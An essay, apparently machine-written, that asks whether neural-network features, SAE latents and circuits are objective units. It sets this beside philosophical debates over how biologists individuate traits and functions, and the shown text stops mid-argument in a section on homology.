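# Whether features and circuits in neural networks are objective units or depend on the analyst

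## Features, neurons and circuits, and what it means to call them real

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts. Engineers choose how a network learns, but an automatic training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody records what each number is for. Researchers therefore have to work out after training which parts turn an input into an output. They usually report neurons, features and circuits. They disagree about whether these parts have their own boundaries or whether the boundaries depend on the researcher's question, method and settings. Biologists and philosophers have long had a similar disagreement about what makes something a single trait of an organism.

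A neural network consists of layers, and for any given input each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of d numbers fixes a point in a d-dimensional space, so researchers call the list an activation vector and the space activation space. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, usually taken after the layer has applied its nonlinear function. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running total called the residual stream, with one vector for each word or word-piece of the text. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position, and both add their results to the residual stream.

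### Neurons and directions

Neurons are an obvious candidate for the units of a network, and in some parts of it they can reasonably be treated as units. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes different from other directions in the space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate its axes, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same computation with a different set of "neurons".

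Even an MLP neuron is often a poor unit of explanation. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a single neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the neuron have a large activation for two distinct concepts and that changing this activation alter the network's behaviour on both.

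Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed weighted mixture of neurons. To measure how far an activation vector points along it, one multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and adds the results (the dot product). According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts along such directions, so an activation vector is roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The weak version of the hypothesis, that this holds for some concepts, has decent support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from a network's activations, and adding a direction to the activations can shift behaviour in the expected way. The strong version is that this holds for all concepts, and Barez and colleagues list a good number of counterexamples to it, including features that spread over several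 interacting subspaces.

### Superposition

If concepts lie along directions, a network could represent more concepts than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these extra directions to encode more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explored the idea in 2022 with a toy network, which Bereska and Gavves describe. The network compresses a list of concept strengths z into a shorter vector h = Wz and is trained to recover the list as z′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with a loss that counts errors more heavily for more important concepts.

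For example, a network can represent three concepts in two dimensions. Let b be zero, and let W assign the concepts three arrows of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, so that each arrow has a dot product of −1/2 with each of the others. When only the first concept is present, z is (1, 0, 0), and the readout before ReLU is (1, −1/2, −1/2). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the network recovers z perfectly. When the first two concepts are present together, the readout is (1/2, 1/2, −1), and the network recovers both at half strength. Packing three concepts into two dimensions therefore causes little error as long as they seldom occur together. It also produces polysemantic neurons, because there are too few axes for each arrow to have its own.

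Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons have other possible explanations. There may be no more features than neurons, with the features lying at an angle to the neuron axes, or noise during training may spread one feature over several neurons. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The claim that a network has more features than dimensions also assumes that there is a fact about how many features it has, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

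### Sparse autoencoders

The instrument that researchers most often use to look for these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. They train it on the activations that one part of the main network produces over a large body of text. For an activation vector a it computes

f = σ(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. It turns a into a list f of m numbers, where m is usually several times larger than the number of neurons, and σ is a function such as ReLU that lets no negative number through. Each entry of the list is a latent. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild a. Column i of the matrix D is the direction that belongs to latent i, so â is a sum of these directions, each scaled by the activation of its latent, plus a constant c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average:

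L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error on the left pushes the SAE to keep the information in a. The sum on the right is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's activation and so pushes the SAE to rebuild a from few directions. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Trainers also hold each column of D to length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns, without making f any sparser. Some variants drop the penalty and allow at most k latents to be active at once. In both cases the analyst has picked a layer, a body of text, a value for λ or k, and the dictionary size m.

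Without the sparsity term, the method would do very little to determine which latents are learned. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that if an autoencoder aims only at reconstruction, any reversible transformation of the latents can be undone in the decoder, leaving the loss unchanged. Sparsity reduces the number of possible solutions, but a sparse description need not be a basic one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE may learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them per input. A larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one per input.

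The nine combined latents give a lower loss than six separate ones, although six properties are enough to describe everything in the data. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length one and are at right angles, the penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, with a single "blue square" latent. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so only the penalty differs.

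*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, tested whether latents merely duplicate individual neurons. It reports that for 82% of a random sample of latents from a dictionary of about a million, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. This is good evidence that SAEs pick up something that inspecting neurons would miss, but it has no bearing on whether a second SAE with different settings would pick up the same thing.

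### Circuits, ablation and patching

A latent or a neuron belongs to one place in the network, while a circuit involves several parts working together. One can draw a network's computation as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP blocks (or features), with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph that, according to the analyst, carries out some chosen behaviour.

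The textbook example of a circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a language model should predict C. Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that two kinds of attention head do this together in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C includes information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer, called the induction head, uses that information to locate the position of C and copy the token.

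To test such a story researchers intervene on the network. In ablation they replace a component's activation with zero or with its average. In patching they replace it with the value it had on another input. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and let M be the margin by which the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". The analyst records what one attention head does on "The capital of Italy is", inserts that activation into the run on the French prompt, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. For any set of components S,

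effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

A large effect means that S matters to the choice between the two cities. The same test works on a single edge. ACDC, an automatic procedure, works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose effect is smaller in magnitude than a threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit, and a higher threshold generally leaves a smaller one.

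If removing a circuit impairs the network's behaviour, that is evidence the circuit is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, the analyst keeps the circuit and replaces everything outside it. Faithfulness is how well the circuit then reproduces the whole network's behaviour, though some authors also require the circuit to be necessary. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Even a circuit that accounts for more may not be the only one, since networks often contain redundant pathways and researchers have found different circuits when analysing the same model in different ways.

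### What the word "feature" refers to

Joshi and colleagues list four senses in which interpretability researchers use "feature": an individual neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary, or a node in a circuit. They think the variation reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis, not just sloppy wording. In all four senses, a feature is something inside the network that researchers can intervene on.

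People also use "feature" for things outside the network, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of mind, finds both usages within single papers. In the 2020 paper that launched research on circuits, for example, Olah and colleagues wrote both that networks consist of features and that some neurons recognise features of dogs. To separate the two usages, the essay borrows a distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science between a representation's content, which is what it is about, and its vehicle, which is whatever carries it. A map's lines are its vehicle, and the territory is its content.

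The distinction matters because researchers can know what a network represents, its content, without knowing which part of the network is the vehicle that represents it. They might establish that an image classifier represents dogs, and not just fluffy things, but not know whether the vehicle is a neuron, a direction or something more spread out. Most of the argument over objective units is about vehicles.

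Definitions of a feature also differ in how much they require. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, a requirement so strict that a network might have no features at all. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. Barez and colleagues take a position between these two, defining a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal effect on that concept's expression. They warn that a direction which steers a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several structures behind refusal. The term "latent" is useful because it means only a candidate feature and leaves open what a feature is.

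### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a unit real may mean any of the following.

- The unit exists. Something in the network answers to the description, for instance a direction that tracks refusals and changes them when someone pushes on it.
- Its boundary is independent of the analyst. The unit would begin and end in the same place whoever was asking, and for whatever purpose.
- The division is unique. Only one way of cutting up the network meets the stated criteria. Researchers then call the result identifiable.
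- The division is useful. It helps people to predict, repair or steer the network.

Researchers can easily confuse one of these with another. For example, an experiment may show that a circuit can produce a behaviour, and the researchers then describe it as *the* circuit for that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure is uncertain because their pilot study inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely.

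A description can also be useful without matching a unit in the computation. A linear classifier that reads a grammatical property off a network's activations could help a linguist whether or not the network uses that property. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed one property at a time from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Joshi and colleagues report that how accurately a classifier could read a property did not indicate how much the property mattered for BERT's task of predicting words. Even a unique answer may depend on the analyst. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions along which data vary most. It returns a single answer for nearly any dataset, but only after the analyst has decided to look for variance.

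The most demanding standard in the literature comes from Leask and colleagues, who call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (no member splits into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs do not produce such a set, and they are unsure whether one exists. The standard also needs a rule for what counts as splitting. Bereska and Gavves base their rule on statistical independence, and a different rule could yield different atomic units.

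### Relative to an interest, relative to a method, or arbitrary

If a unit's boundary does depend on the analyst, it may be interest-relative, meaning that it depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Circuits are interest-relative almost by definition, because a subgraph is always a circuit *for* some behaviour. Latents can be too. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming the directions in SAE dictionaries, notes that a feature may be of interest because information can be read from it, because it takes part in a computation, or because intervening on it changes behaviour. Analysts with different purposes may therefore pick out different latents.

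A boundary is method-relative if it shifts with the method or its settings while the question stays fixed. Analysts can change which circuit they find by ablating with averages instead of zeros, or change which latents they find by doubling the dictionary size. Dependence on the method and dependence on the analyst's interests sometimes overlap. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task, so the setting in effect reflects the researcher's interests.

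Neither kind of dependence makes a unit arbitrary. A unit is arbitrary if nothing about the network or the question gives a reason to choose it over the alternatives, as with the axes of the residual stream. Joshi and colleagues give a good example of something that depends on method without being arbitrary. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look, weigh and feel the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference, which existed before anyone tested for it. Similarly, someone has to ask which heads continue a repeated sequence, but some answers to that question are wrong.

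Still, dependence on method is probably more worrying than dependence on the analyst's question. Two analysts who ask different questions can both be right even if they identify different units. But if they ask the same question and get different units only because they chose different thresholds or dictionary sizes, they need a reason to prefer one setting.

### The main positions

The most ambitious position is that networks have a list of true features that researchers could discover. In 2020, Olah and colleagues compared features to the cells of organisms. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that an SAE with a large enough dictionary might find the true features. A looser version of this hope is still current. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as resting on the belief that networks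 have a mechanistic description which humans can uncover and understand, though it adds that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) more cautiously calls it a working assumption that features are the fundamental components of networks.

Others treat decompositions as tools and judge them by what people can do with them. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for measuring progress by performance on well-chosen practice tasks. Joshi and colleagues replied that success on a practice task carries over to other situations only if it rules out rival internal explanations that would do as well on the task but fail elsewhere.

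Joshi and colleagues lean toward a third position, that some structure in a network is objective but its division into units is not. On this view, the evidence identifies a family of descriptions that can be translated into each other, and what they have in common is objective. Cartesian and polar coordinates, for example, describe the same geometry. Similarly, the repeating pattern of atoms in a crystal is a fact about the crystal, but one could build that pattern by copying any of many different cells, and no measurement will show which of them is the real one.

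## Whether the boundaries of biological traits depend on the investigator's interests

Biologists count traits, compare them across species and ask what they are for, usually without defining what a trait is. They have done well without a definition. Mendel, for example, worked out how peas inherit their traits without settling what makes something one trait rather than two. But claims about what a trait is for, or which species have it, often depend on what counts as one trait. Someone who says that human language evolved for a certain purpose assumes that language is a single trait, and someone who says that only humans have language assumes that it is a different trait from the calls of vervet monkeys.

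Colin Allen (2002), in *Real Traits, Real Functions?*, argued that such assumptions need more attention than they get. Philosophers had written a great deal about what it means for a trait to have a function, but very little about what it means to be a trait (or a "character", as many biologists call it). The two main accounts of function place different requirements on traits, and they seem to differ on whether a trait's boundaries are up to the investigator.

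### Two accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Most people would say that only the pumping is its function, but it is hard to explain why.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that someone wants to explain. One of its examples is an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine can do a certain task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker does many things in a day, but his function is whatever helps explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes several products, something he does may be his function with respect to one and irrelevant to another.

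Cummins's definition makes this relativity explicit. Relative to an analysis A of a system s's capacity to ψ, a part x functions as a φ in s just in case

- x is capable of φ-ing in s, and
- A "appropriately and adequately" accounts for s's capacity to ψ, partly by appealing to x's capacity to φ in s.

In the usual example, x is the heart, s is the circulatory system, φ-ing is pumping, and the capacity ψ is transporting food, oxygen and waste. Functions in this sense are causal-role functions, which depend on how the system works now, not on its history.

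The rival account is historical. Larry Wright proposed a version in a 1973 article, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with reorienting the whole debate. Ruth Millikan developed a similar theory in detail in a 1984 book. In Buller's standard formulation, a present-day trait T has the function of producing an effect E if and only if, at some point in evolutionary history, there was selection for T over the alternatives because T had produced E. Hearts have the function of pumping because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants for that reason. Hearts also thump, but thumping is not their function because it gave those ancestors no such advantage. Functions in this sense are called selected-effect functions or, in much of the literature, etiological functions.

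A trait can have a causal-role function before it has the corresponding selected-effect function. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) explain in *Sex and Death* that biologists think feathers evolved from reptilian scales because they helped to regulate body temperature, and that birds later came to use them for flight. If so, feathers had a causal-role function in flight as soon as they helped a bird to fly, but acquired a selected-effect function in flight only once selection had favoured them for it.

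The accounts differ more clearly over a heart too deformed to pump. On Cummins's definition, such a heart does not have the function of pumping, because it lacks the capacity, so we cannot call it malfunctioning. Critics often object to this, but according to Allen, Cummins was content to deny that science has much use for the notion of malfunction. A selected-effect account can call this heart malfunctioning, because the function comes from what earlier hearts did. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, considers it quite important that a device can have a function it cannot perform.

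Cummins, for his part, objected to the historical approach because he denied that a part's function explains why the part is there. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, which expels excess water. He noted that some marine protozoans have one too, although they have the opposite problem, and that the explanation is almost certainly the same in both cases, namely that the organism inherited a genetic plan for a vacuole. In his view, selection cannot rewrite such plans and only weeds out organisms that carry bad ones. This objection seems to leave room for a selected-effect account, which appeals to exactly that weeding. Still, Cummins was probably right that biologists can analyse how a part works without settling its history. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, anatomists would go on explaining how their wings enable them to fly.

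Allen thinks biology has uses for both accounts, so he does not choose between them. In *Function without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder likewise argue that Cummins's concept, though unpopular with philosophers of biology, is central to some biological research.

### What each account requires of a trait

Selection works over generations, so a selected-effect account has to treat a heart today and an ancestor's heart as instances of one trait, even though their shapes and some of the genes behind them will differ. The trait also has to be heritable, or selection could not act on it. Calling a heart malformed means already counting it as a heart, so hearts cannot be defined by what they currently do.

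To attribute a causal-role function to a trait, an investigator need only be able to identify the trait as a component that makes a distinctive contribution to the capacity being explained. The definition does not restrict which capacities are worth explaining.

In practice biologists of both kinds need something more, because they learn about functions largely by comparing species. Nobody can observe the ancestors of living birds, so a claim about what ancestral feathers did rests partly on what similar structures do in related animals. That requires some way of saying when two species have the same trait. (Sameness due to common descent is called homology, and whether biologists can establish it without first deciding what the traits are is a dispute of its own.)

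Allen calls an account of traits effectively realist if it puts relatively strong constraints on what counts as a trait, and effectively nominalist if it does not. The word "effectively" distinguishes these positions from those in metaphysics, where nominalists deny that abstract categories really exist. A biologist could accept strict rules for identifying traits without having an opinion about that. Supporters of selected-effect functions tend towards effective realism and supporters of causal-role functions towards effective nominalism, but what a function is and what counts as a trait are separate questions.

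### Boundaries that the describer sets

In 1965, Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert stated the nominalist view with unusual frankness. They defined a "feature" as any part or attribute of an organism that can be the subject of a sentence describing it. By this definition, a hand and the left half of a hand are both features. They accepted that "the limits of a feature are generally set arbitrarily."

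The next sentence in their paper, which Allen also quotes, makes the claim milder. They wrote that an anatomist's boundaries are almost always arbitrary *with regard to* development, genetics and evolution, and that biologists in other fields should therefore not assume that anatomical units are real or absolute units for their own studies. The anatomist could still have good anatomical reasons for drawing the line where he did. The boundaries they describe are closer to depending on a purpose than to being drawn for no reason.

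Whether biologists count something as a trait or as a variety of a trait similarly depends on how wide a group of animals they are comparing. Niles Eldredge and Joel Cracraft, in a 1980 book on reconstructing evolutionary history, distinguished characters from character-states. Birds share the character "feathers", and particular colours and textures of feather are its states. But someone comparing all vertebrates could treat body covering as the character and feathers as one of its states, alongside scales and skin.

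Eldredge and Cracraft used similarity to decide when two animals share a character. They were a little embarrassed about this, since in practice things count as similar when biologists judge them to be. Allen calls their account effectively nominalist because it gives no criterion independent of those judgements. He does not infer that they were nominalists by conviction, since they may not have known what the criterion was.

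Cummins's account of function is effectively nominalist in the same sense. In Allen's example, the sound of the heart has a function relative to the body's capacity to indicate heart disease to a physician, but none relative to the body's capacity to move around. The two statements are equally true because they concern different capacities, and an investigator picks the capacity according to what he wants to explain.

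Picking a capacity does not settle everything, however. Cummins considered a deliberately silly analysis in which every part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises add up to a "circulatory noise", and the heart's beating explains why the noise throbs. All of it is presumably true. Is it therefore the heart's function to throb? Cummins replied that an analysis is worth more

- the less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain,
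- the more they differ from it in type, and
- the more complex the organisation needed to get from one to the other.

The analysis of circulatory noise does badly on every criterion, since it explains a noise by smaller noises. He thought talk of functions was strained and pointless here, but he admitted that this case differs from a good one in degree.

In a 1975 footnote, Cummins wrote that something is part of the nervous system because its capacities figure in an analysis of the organism's capacity to respond to stimuli, coordinate movement and so on. Glial cells, which sit among the nerve cells, are certainly part of the brain, but in 1975 it was an open question whether they were part of the nervous system or merely auxiliary to it. The system's boundary therefore depends on which capacity an investigator chooses to explain. Once that choice is made, whether glial cells fall inside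 the boundary depends on what they do.

Allen acknowledges that a follower of Cummins may choose systems and capacities that are real by some objective standard, in which case the functions of their components may be real too. Cummins's account also rules out invented parts, because they cannot appear in an adequate causal explanation. The account is still effectively nominalist because any further constraint has to come from outside it. For example, its definition of function does not require biologists to restrict themselves to hearts and livers.

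Investigators may draw a trait's boundaries as broadly as they like, but when they compare distant species, very broad boundaries tend to leave them with nothing to explain. Human legs and parrot wings both serve locomotion, so one might try to give them the same function by describing them abstractly enough. Allen asks how to complete the sentence "legs and wings both contribute to locomotion by …" in a way that covers both walking and flying. Perhaps both push against the surroundings, which push back and accelerate the animal, but this is little more than Newton's third law and explains hardly anything about how either animal moves. The same problem arises when someone asks what feathers, skin and scales all do.

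The account does not settle some disputes. Linguists tend to stress how human language differs from the signalling of other animals, while people who study animal behaviour tend to stress the similarities. If both groups identify traits by perceived similarity, then language and monkey calls have the same function relative to one explanatory aim and different functions relative to another. Allen leaves open whether this is a defect.

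### Shared evolutionary history as the boundary

A realist wants a criterion that divides an organism into the same traits no matter who applies it. Allen develops one from brief remarks in a 1996 book by Peter Godfrey-Smith. While discussing the function of the mind, Godfrey-Smith worried that "cognition" might be a collection of capacities with different evolutionary histories rather than one trait. He did not turn this worry into a definition, but Allen defines a single trait as any feature of an organism, possibly a complex one, whose components share an evolutionary history.

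The criterion has some attractions. A heart would count as one trait because its chambers and valves evolved together, which is a fact about the past that does not depend on anyone's interests. The effect of a single gene variant on the body would also count, as a limiting case, since it has no parts with separate histories. The shared history need not be a history of selection, so the criterion can allow for traits that are useless or harmful.

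Allen's main objection is that sharing a history is almost always a matter of degree. A finger shares history with the other fingers, the fingers with the hand, the hand with the arm, the arm with the torso, and all of these with the circulatory and nervous systems. The criterion therefore needs a threshold for how much shared history makes one trait, and the history itself does not determine that threshold. A low threshold would turn most of the body into a single trait, while a higher one might separate the fingers.

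One cut-off that would not be arbitrary is to require that the genes responsible for all of a trait's components be completely linked, so that organisms always inherit them together. But this criterion would be nearly useless for identifying traits, because few complex traits would meet it, and those few would probably not match anything that people ordinarily call a trait.

A further difficulty is that genes serve more than one structure. Some squid keep light-producing bacteria in light organs, which contain high densities of proteins also found in eye lenses and ordinary muscle. Allen takes this to indicate that lenses and muscle share an evolutionary history, but hardly anyone would count them as the same trait.

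The squid example is weaker than it looks. Allen cites a 1992 paper by Montgomery and McFall-Ngai, whose title describes the lens of the light organ as derived from muscle but "biochemically convergent" with the lens of the eye. Convergence means that two things became alike independently, so the light organ's lens would share a history with muscle but resemble the eye's lens because similar proteins were recruited separately. A defender of the criterion could reply that Allen has confused the history of some molecules with the history of the structures they make up. This is a fair reply, but it requires the criterion to specify whether the history of the molecules or of the structures counts, and "common evolutionary history" does not specify this.

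The problem of degrees arises even without the squid example, but it need not make comparisons between body parts depend on the investigator's interests. It may be objective that a finger shares more history with the next finger than with the liver, and two biologists with quite different interests could agree on many such comparisons. They would still have no reason to conclude from them that there is a specific number of traits.

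### Whether causal knowledge can justify a division

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin were sceptical about such divisions for a related reason. In a well-known 1979 paper, they attacked what they saw as an excessive reliance on natural selection in evolutionary biology. According to the handbook chapter *Adaptationism*, part of their complaint was that biologists had come to see organisms as patchworks of traits, each selected as the solution to some problem. Gould and Lewontin thought that organisms are too tightly integrated to be divided this way. They called the question of what a trait is a vital issue but did not discuss it, for lack of space.

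Allen quotes a passage on the subject and attributes it to their joint paper, but it comes from *Adaptation*, an article Lewontin published alone the year before (Lewontin 1978). Lewontin wrote that to treat each part of an organism as an adaptation, one must make two "a priori decisions" about how to divide the organism and what problem each part solves. He asked whether the leg is a unit in evolution and, if so, what to say about the foot, a single toe, or one bone of a toe.

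Lewontin's best example is the human chin. Adult humans look more like young apes than like adult apes in most respects, but the chin is an exception, because apes have none at any age and it grows relatively larger in humans. Attempts to explain its function were unconvincing. Then biologists noticed that the lower jaw consists of two growth fields, one for the jawbone and one for the part that holds the teeth. Both have shrunk in human evolution, but the second has shrunk somewhat faster, which leaves the bone below it sticking out. Lewontin concluded that the chin is "a mental construct rather than a unit in evolution". Biologists can still ask why the two fields shrank at different rates without treating the chin as a unit.

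In his 1997 doctoral dissertation, Glenn Sanford replied to the general charge that biologists must divide organisms a priori. He argued that someone who understands the causal mechanisms at work can use that knowledge to identify traits, so the division comes after the research. Allen thinks the real issue between them is whether biological theory provides any way to make the divisions, because a division without a reason from an empirical theory is arbitrary, however much the biologist has looked at the animal.

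The chin seems to support Sanford more than it supports Lewontin's general scepticism. Lewontin could call it a mental construct only because he thought growth fields divided up the jaw better, and he got those fields from knowledge of how jaws develop. But the chin's status is still unsettled. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023), in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, note that sexual selection has probably affected the chin's shape, which would make it an adaptation by some definitions. They think that whether the chin is an adaptation depends partly on whether the trait is the piece of bone or its shape.

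Causal knowledge also faces the problem that causal independence comes in degrees. One promising idea, which DiFrisco and Ramsey trace to Lewontin's article, is that a trait must be quasi-independent, meaning that it can vary without causing much variation elsewhere in the organism. Experiments can test this causal condition. In 1992, for example, K. E. Weber bred flies for changes in the shape of a seemingly arbitrary region of the wing less than 0.2 millimetres across. The region responded to selection, and the changes stayed largely within it.

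So that tiny patch can evolve more or less by itself, as can the whole wing, and presumably a great many overlapping patches could too. If any degree of quasi-independence is enough, a single wing contains indefinitely many traits. If a high degree is required, someone has to set the threshold. DiFrisco and Ramsey suspect that this threshold would be arbitrary or depend on interests, though they say only that it is not obvious that a biologically meaningful one exists. They think criteria based on how variation arises are more promising than criteria based on selection, but, writing twenty-one years after Allen's paper, they consider the whole problem unsolved.

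### Counting traits

For some purposes, biologists must decide how many traits there are. When they reconstruct ancestry, they often count the characters that species share and treat a higher count as evidence of closer relationship. This works only if the characters are independent. In Allen's example, the number of digits on the left forelimb and the number on the right should not count as two independent characters.

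Suppose species A and B share an unusual number of digits on both forelimbs, while A and C share an unusual pattern of teeth. A biologist who counts each limb separately gets two shared characters for grouping A with B and one for grouping A with C. If he counts digit number once, the evidence is tied. The double count alone has produced a family tree that the evidence does not support.

The numbers of digits on an animal's left and right are not independent evidence about ancestry, presumably because nearly anything that changes one changes the other. It is still logically possible for the two numbers to differ, and as far as anyone knows no law of nature forbids an animal with four digits on the left and five on the right. The example is therefore evidence against the idea that any way of describing an organism is as good as any other. Biologists have chosen to ask about ancestry, but given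 that question, counting the digits twice is a mistake. Allen leaves open whether it would also be a mistake for other purposes.

DiFrisco and Ramsey discuss the claim that most traits are adaptations, which biologists have argued over for decades. Testing it requires either a complete list of an organism's traits or a representative sample, and nobody knows how to produce either. A list with no restrictions would include traits such as being south of the equator on Wednesdays. Selection is a poor guide to what belongs on the list. If a trait is something that selection has shaped, then traits are adaptations by definition, and no evidence could refute the claim. If a trait is anything that selection *could* act on, there are too many to count. For example, a laboratory could breed mice for a particular ratio of heart rate to thigh-bone length, so that ratio would be a trait.

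### Toes plus nose

Such gerrymandered combinations raise a last difficulty for the realist. Allen rejects the argument that an arbitrary grouping of parts is not real and therefore has no function beyond the functions of its parts. He imagines an object made up of himself and the Statue of Liberty. The object is absurd, but it has a definite mass. One could also define its "cohesion" in terms of the gravitational attraction between Allen and the statue. Neither has cohesion alone, but the cohesion of the combined object is an objective property that anyone could in principle calculate at any moment, even though no physicist has any reason to study the object.

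If toes and noses each have a function because of what they contributed to the fitness of ancestors, then the combination of toes and nose has at least those two functions. It might also have one of its own, since good toes and a good nose together may have helped an animal walk towards food that smelled good, which neither could do alone. For example, if good toes alone gave an ancestor 2 extra offspring in every hundred, a good nose alone gave 3, and both together gave 8, the separate contributions would add up to 5 and the other 3 would come from the combination. Allen suggests that in such a case there may have been selection for the combination over and above selection for each part.

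The argument is only about what is possible, and he offers no evidence that toes and noses ever interacted in this way. But if it is right, selected-effect functions lose one of their attractions, which was that the history of selection would give biologists a fairly short list of real traits. Parts of an organism affect each other's usefulness all the time. If every such interaction can give a combination its own function, very many combinations have functions, and most of them would interest nobody.

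This gives a different view of Godfrey-Smith's worry about the mind. Allen thinks the mind is gerrymandered too, though less so than toes plus nose, and he uses learning to argue for this. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus signals another, as when a bell signals food. How easily it does so varies between species, depending on which stimuli went together in the environments where they evolved. In operant conditioning, an animal learns to act for a reward, and how easily it does so depends on other facts about its species' past. Pigeons readily learn to peck at something for food and are much worse at pressing a bar with a foot, while for rats it is the other way round, presumably because the two species feed differently in the wild. Learning therefore has components with different evolutionary histories, so by the criterion of shared history neither learning nor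 cognition, which includes it, is a single trait.

Allen does not think this rules out asking what cognition is for. The components may interact in ways that give the whole a function of its own, as toes and nose might. But we lack a way to say when a combination is too gerrymandered to be worth biologists' attention. Allen doubts one definition of a trait will serve every purpose in biology, and thinks any definition broad enough to cover ancestors and related species will be vague. Human and chimpanzee noses differ in shape and in some of the genes behind them, so neither shape nor genes alone can make them the same trait. Perhaps biologists should accept this vagueness, since the boundaries between species are vague too.

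Once someone has specified toes plus nose as a trait, whether selection ever favoured that combination depends on the past, not on their reasons for asking. Their interests matter earlier, when they choose that combination as the trait to ask about. Allen writes that, for the present, interests and expedience determine the boundaries of the notion of a trait. He concludes that selected-effect functions are perhaps more plentiful, and more relative to interests, than the realists have suggested.

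## Shared ancestry and development as grounds for objective traits

Biologists who compare species often ask whether a bone in one animal is the same bone as one in another, and they can get the answer wrong. In the nineteenth century, Heinrich Rathke showed that the hyoid bone, in the neck, is a modified piece of a gill arch, one of the bars that support the gills in fish. He also showed that other proposed matches between gill arches and structures in the mammalian neck were false. This kind of sameness is called homology, and most biologists now explain it by common descent. If homology also determines what the parts of an organism are, biologists could identify traits without considering anyone's interests.

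### Identifying parts by ancestry

Griffiths (2006), in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, argued that anatomists, physiologists and developmental biologists identify parts by homology. They also study the causal-role functions of parts, and they use that information, like information about structure, as evidence of homology. He was replying to the philosopher Karen Neander, who thought that biologists need selected functions to tell one part from another.

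Allen objected to using shared history as a criterion mainly because it comes in degrees. Griffiths denied that homology comes in degrees. Homologous parts form groups within groups, as species do. A sparrow's wing and a flamingo's wing are both bird wings, bird wings and lizard forelegs are both forelimbs of four-limbed vertebrates, and those forelimbs and the front fins of lobe-finned fish are all front paired appendages. A part either belongs to a given group or does not. When biologists call two parts closely homologous, they mean that both belong to one of the smaller groups, just as closely related species share a recent common ancestor.

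This is a good answer for comparisons between species, but Allen also worried about divisions within a single animal, such as where a finger stops and a hand begins. Biologists can use homology to identify which part of a lizard corresponds to a bird's wing. They can also use it to match individual bones, and presumably halves of bones, so homology alone does not give a list of parts.

Griffiths explained how biologists could arrive at such a list. They can begin with more or less arbitrary characters and improve on them. For example, they might compare an RNA molecule across many species and record which of the four bases each species has at each position. They then look for the family tree that best explains the whole pattern. Some matches turn out to be inherited from a common ancestor and others to be coincidences. If some characters remain stable and support the same tree, that is a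 reason to think they are real units, even though the biologists began with a list chosen for convenience.

He also argued that classification by selected function depends on classification by homology, and not the reverse. The argument has three steps:

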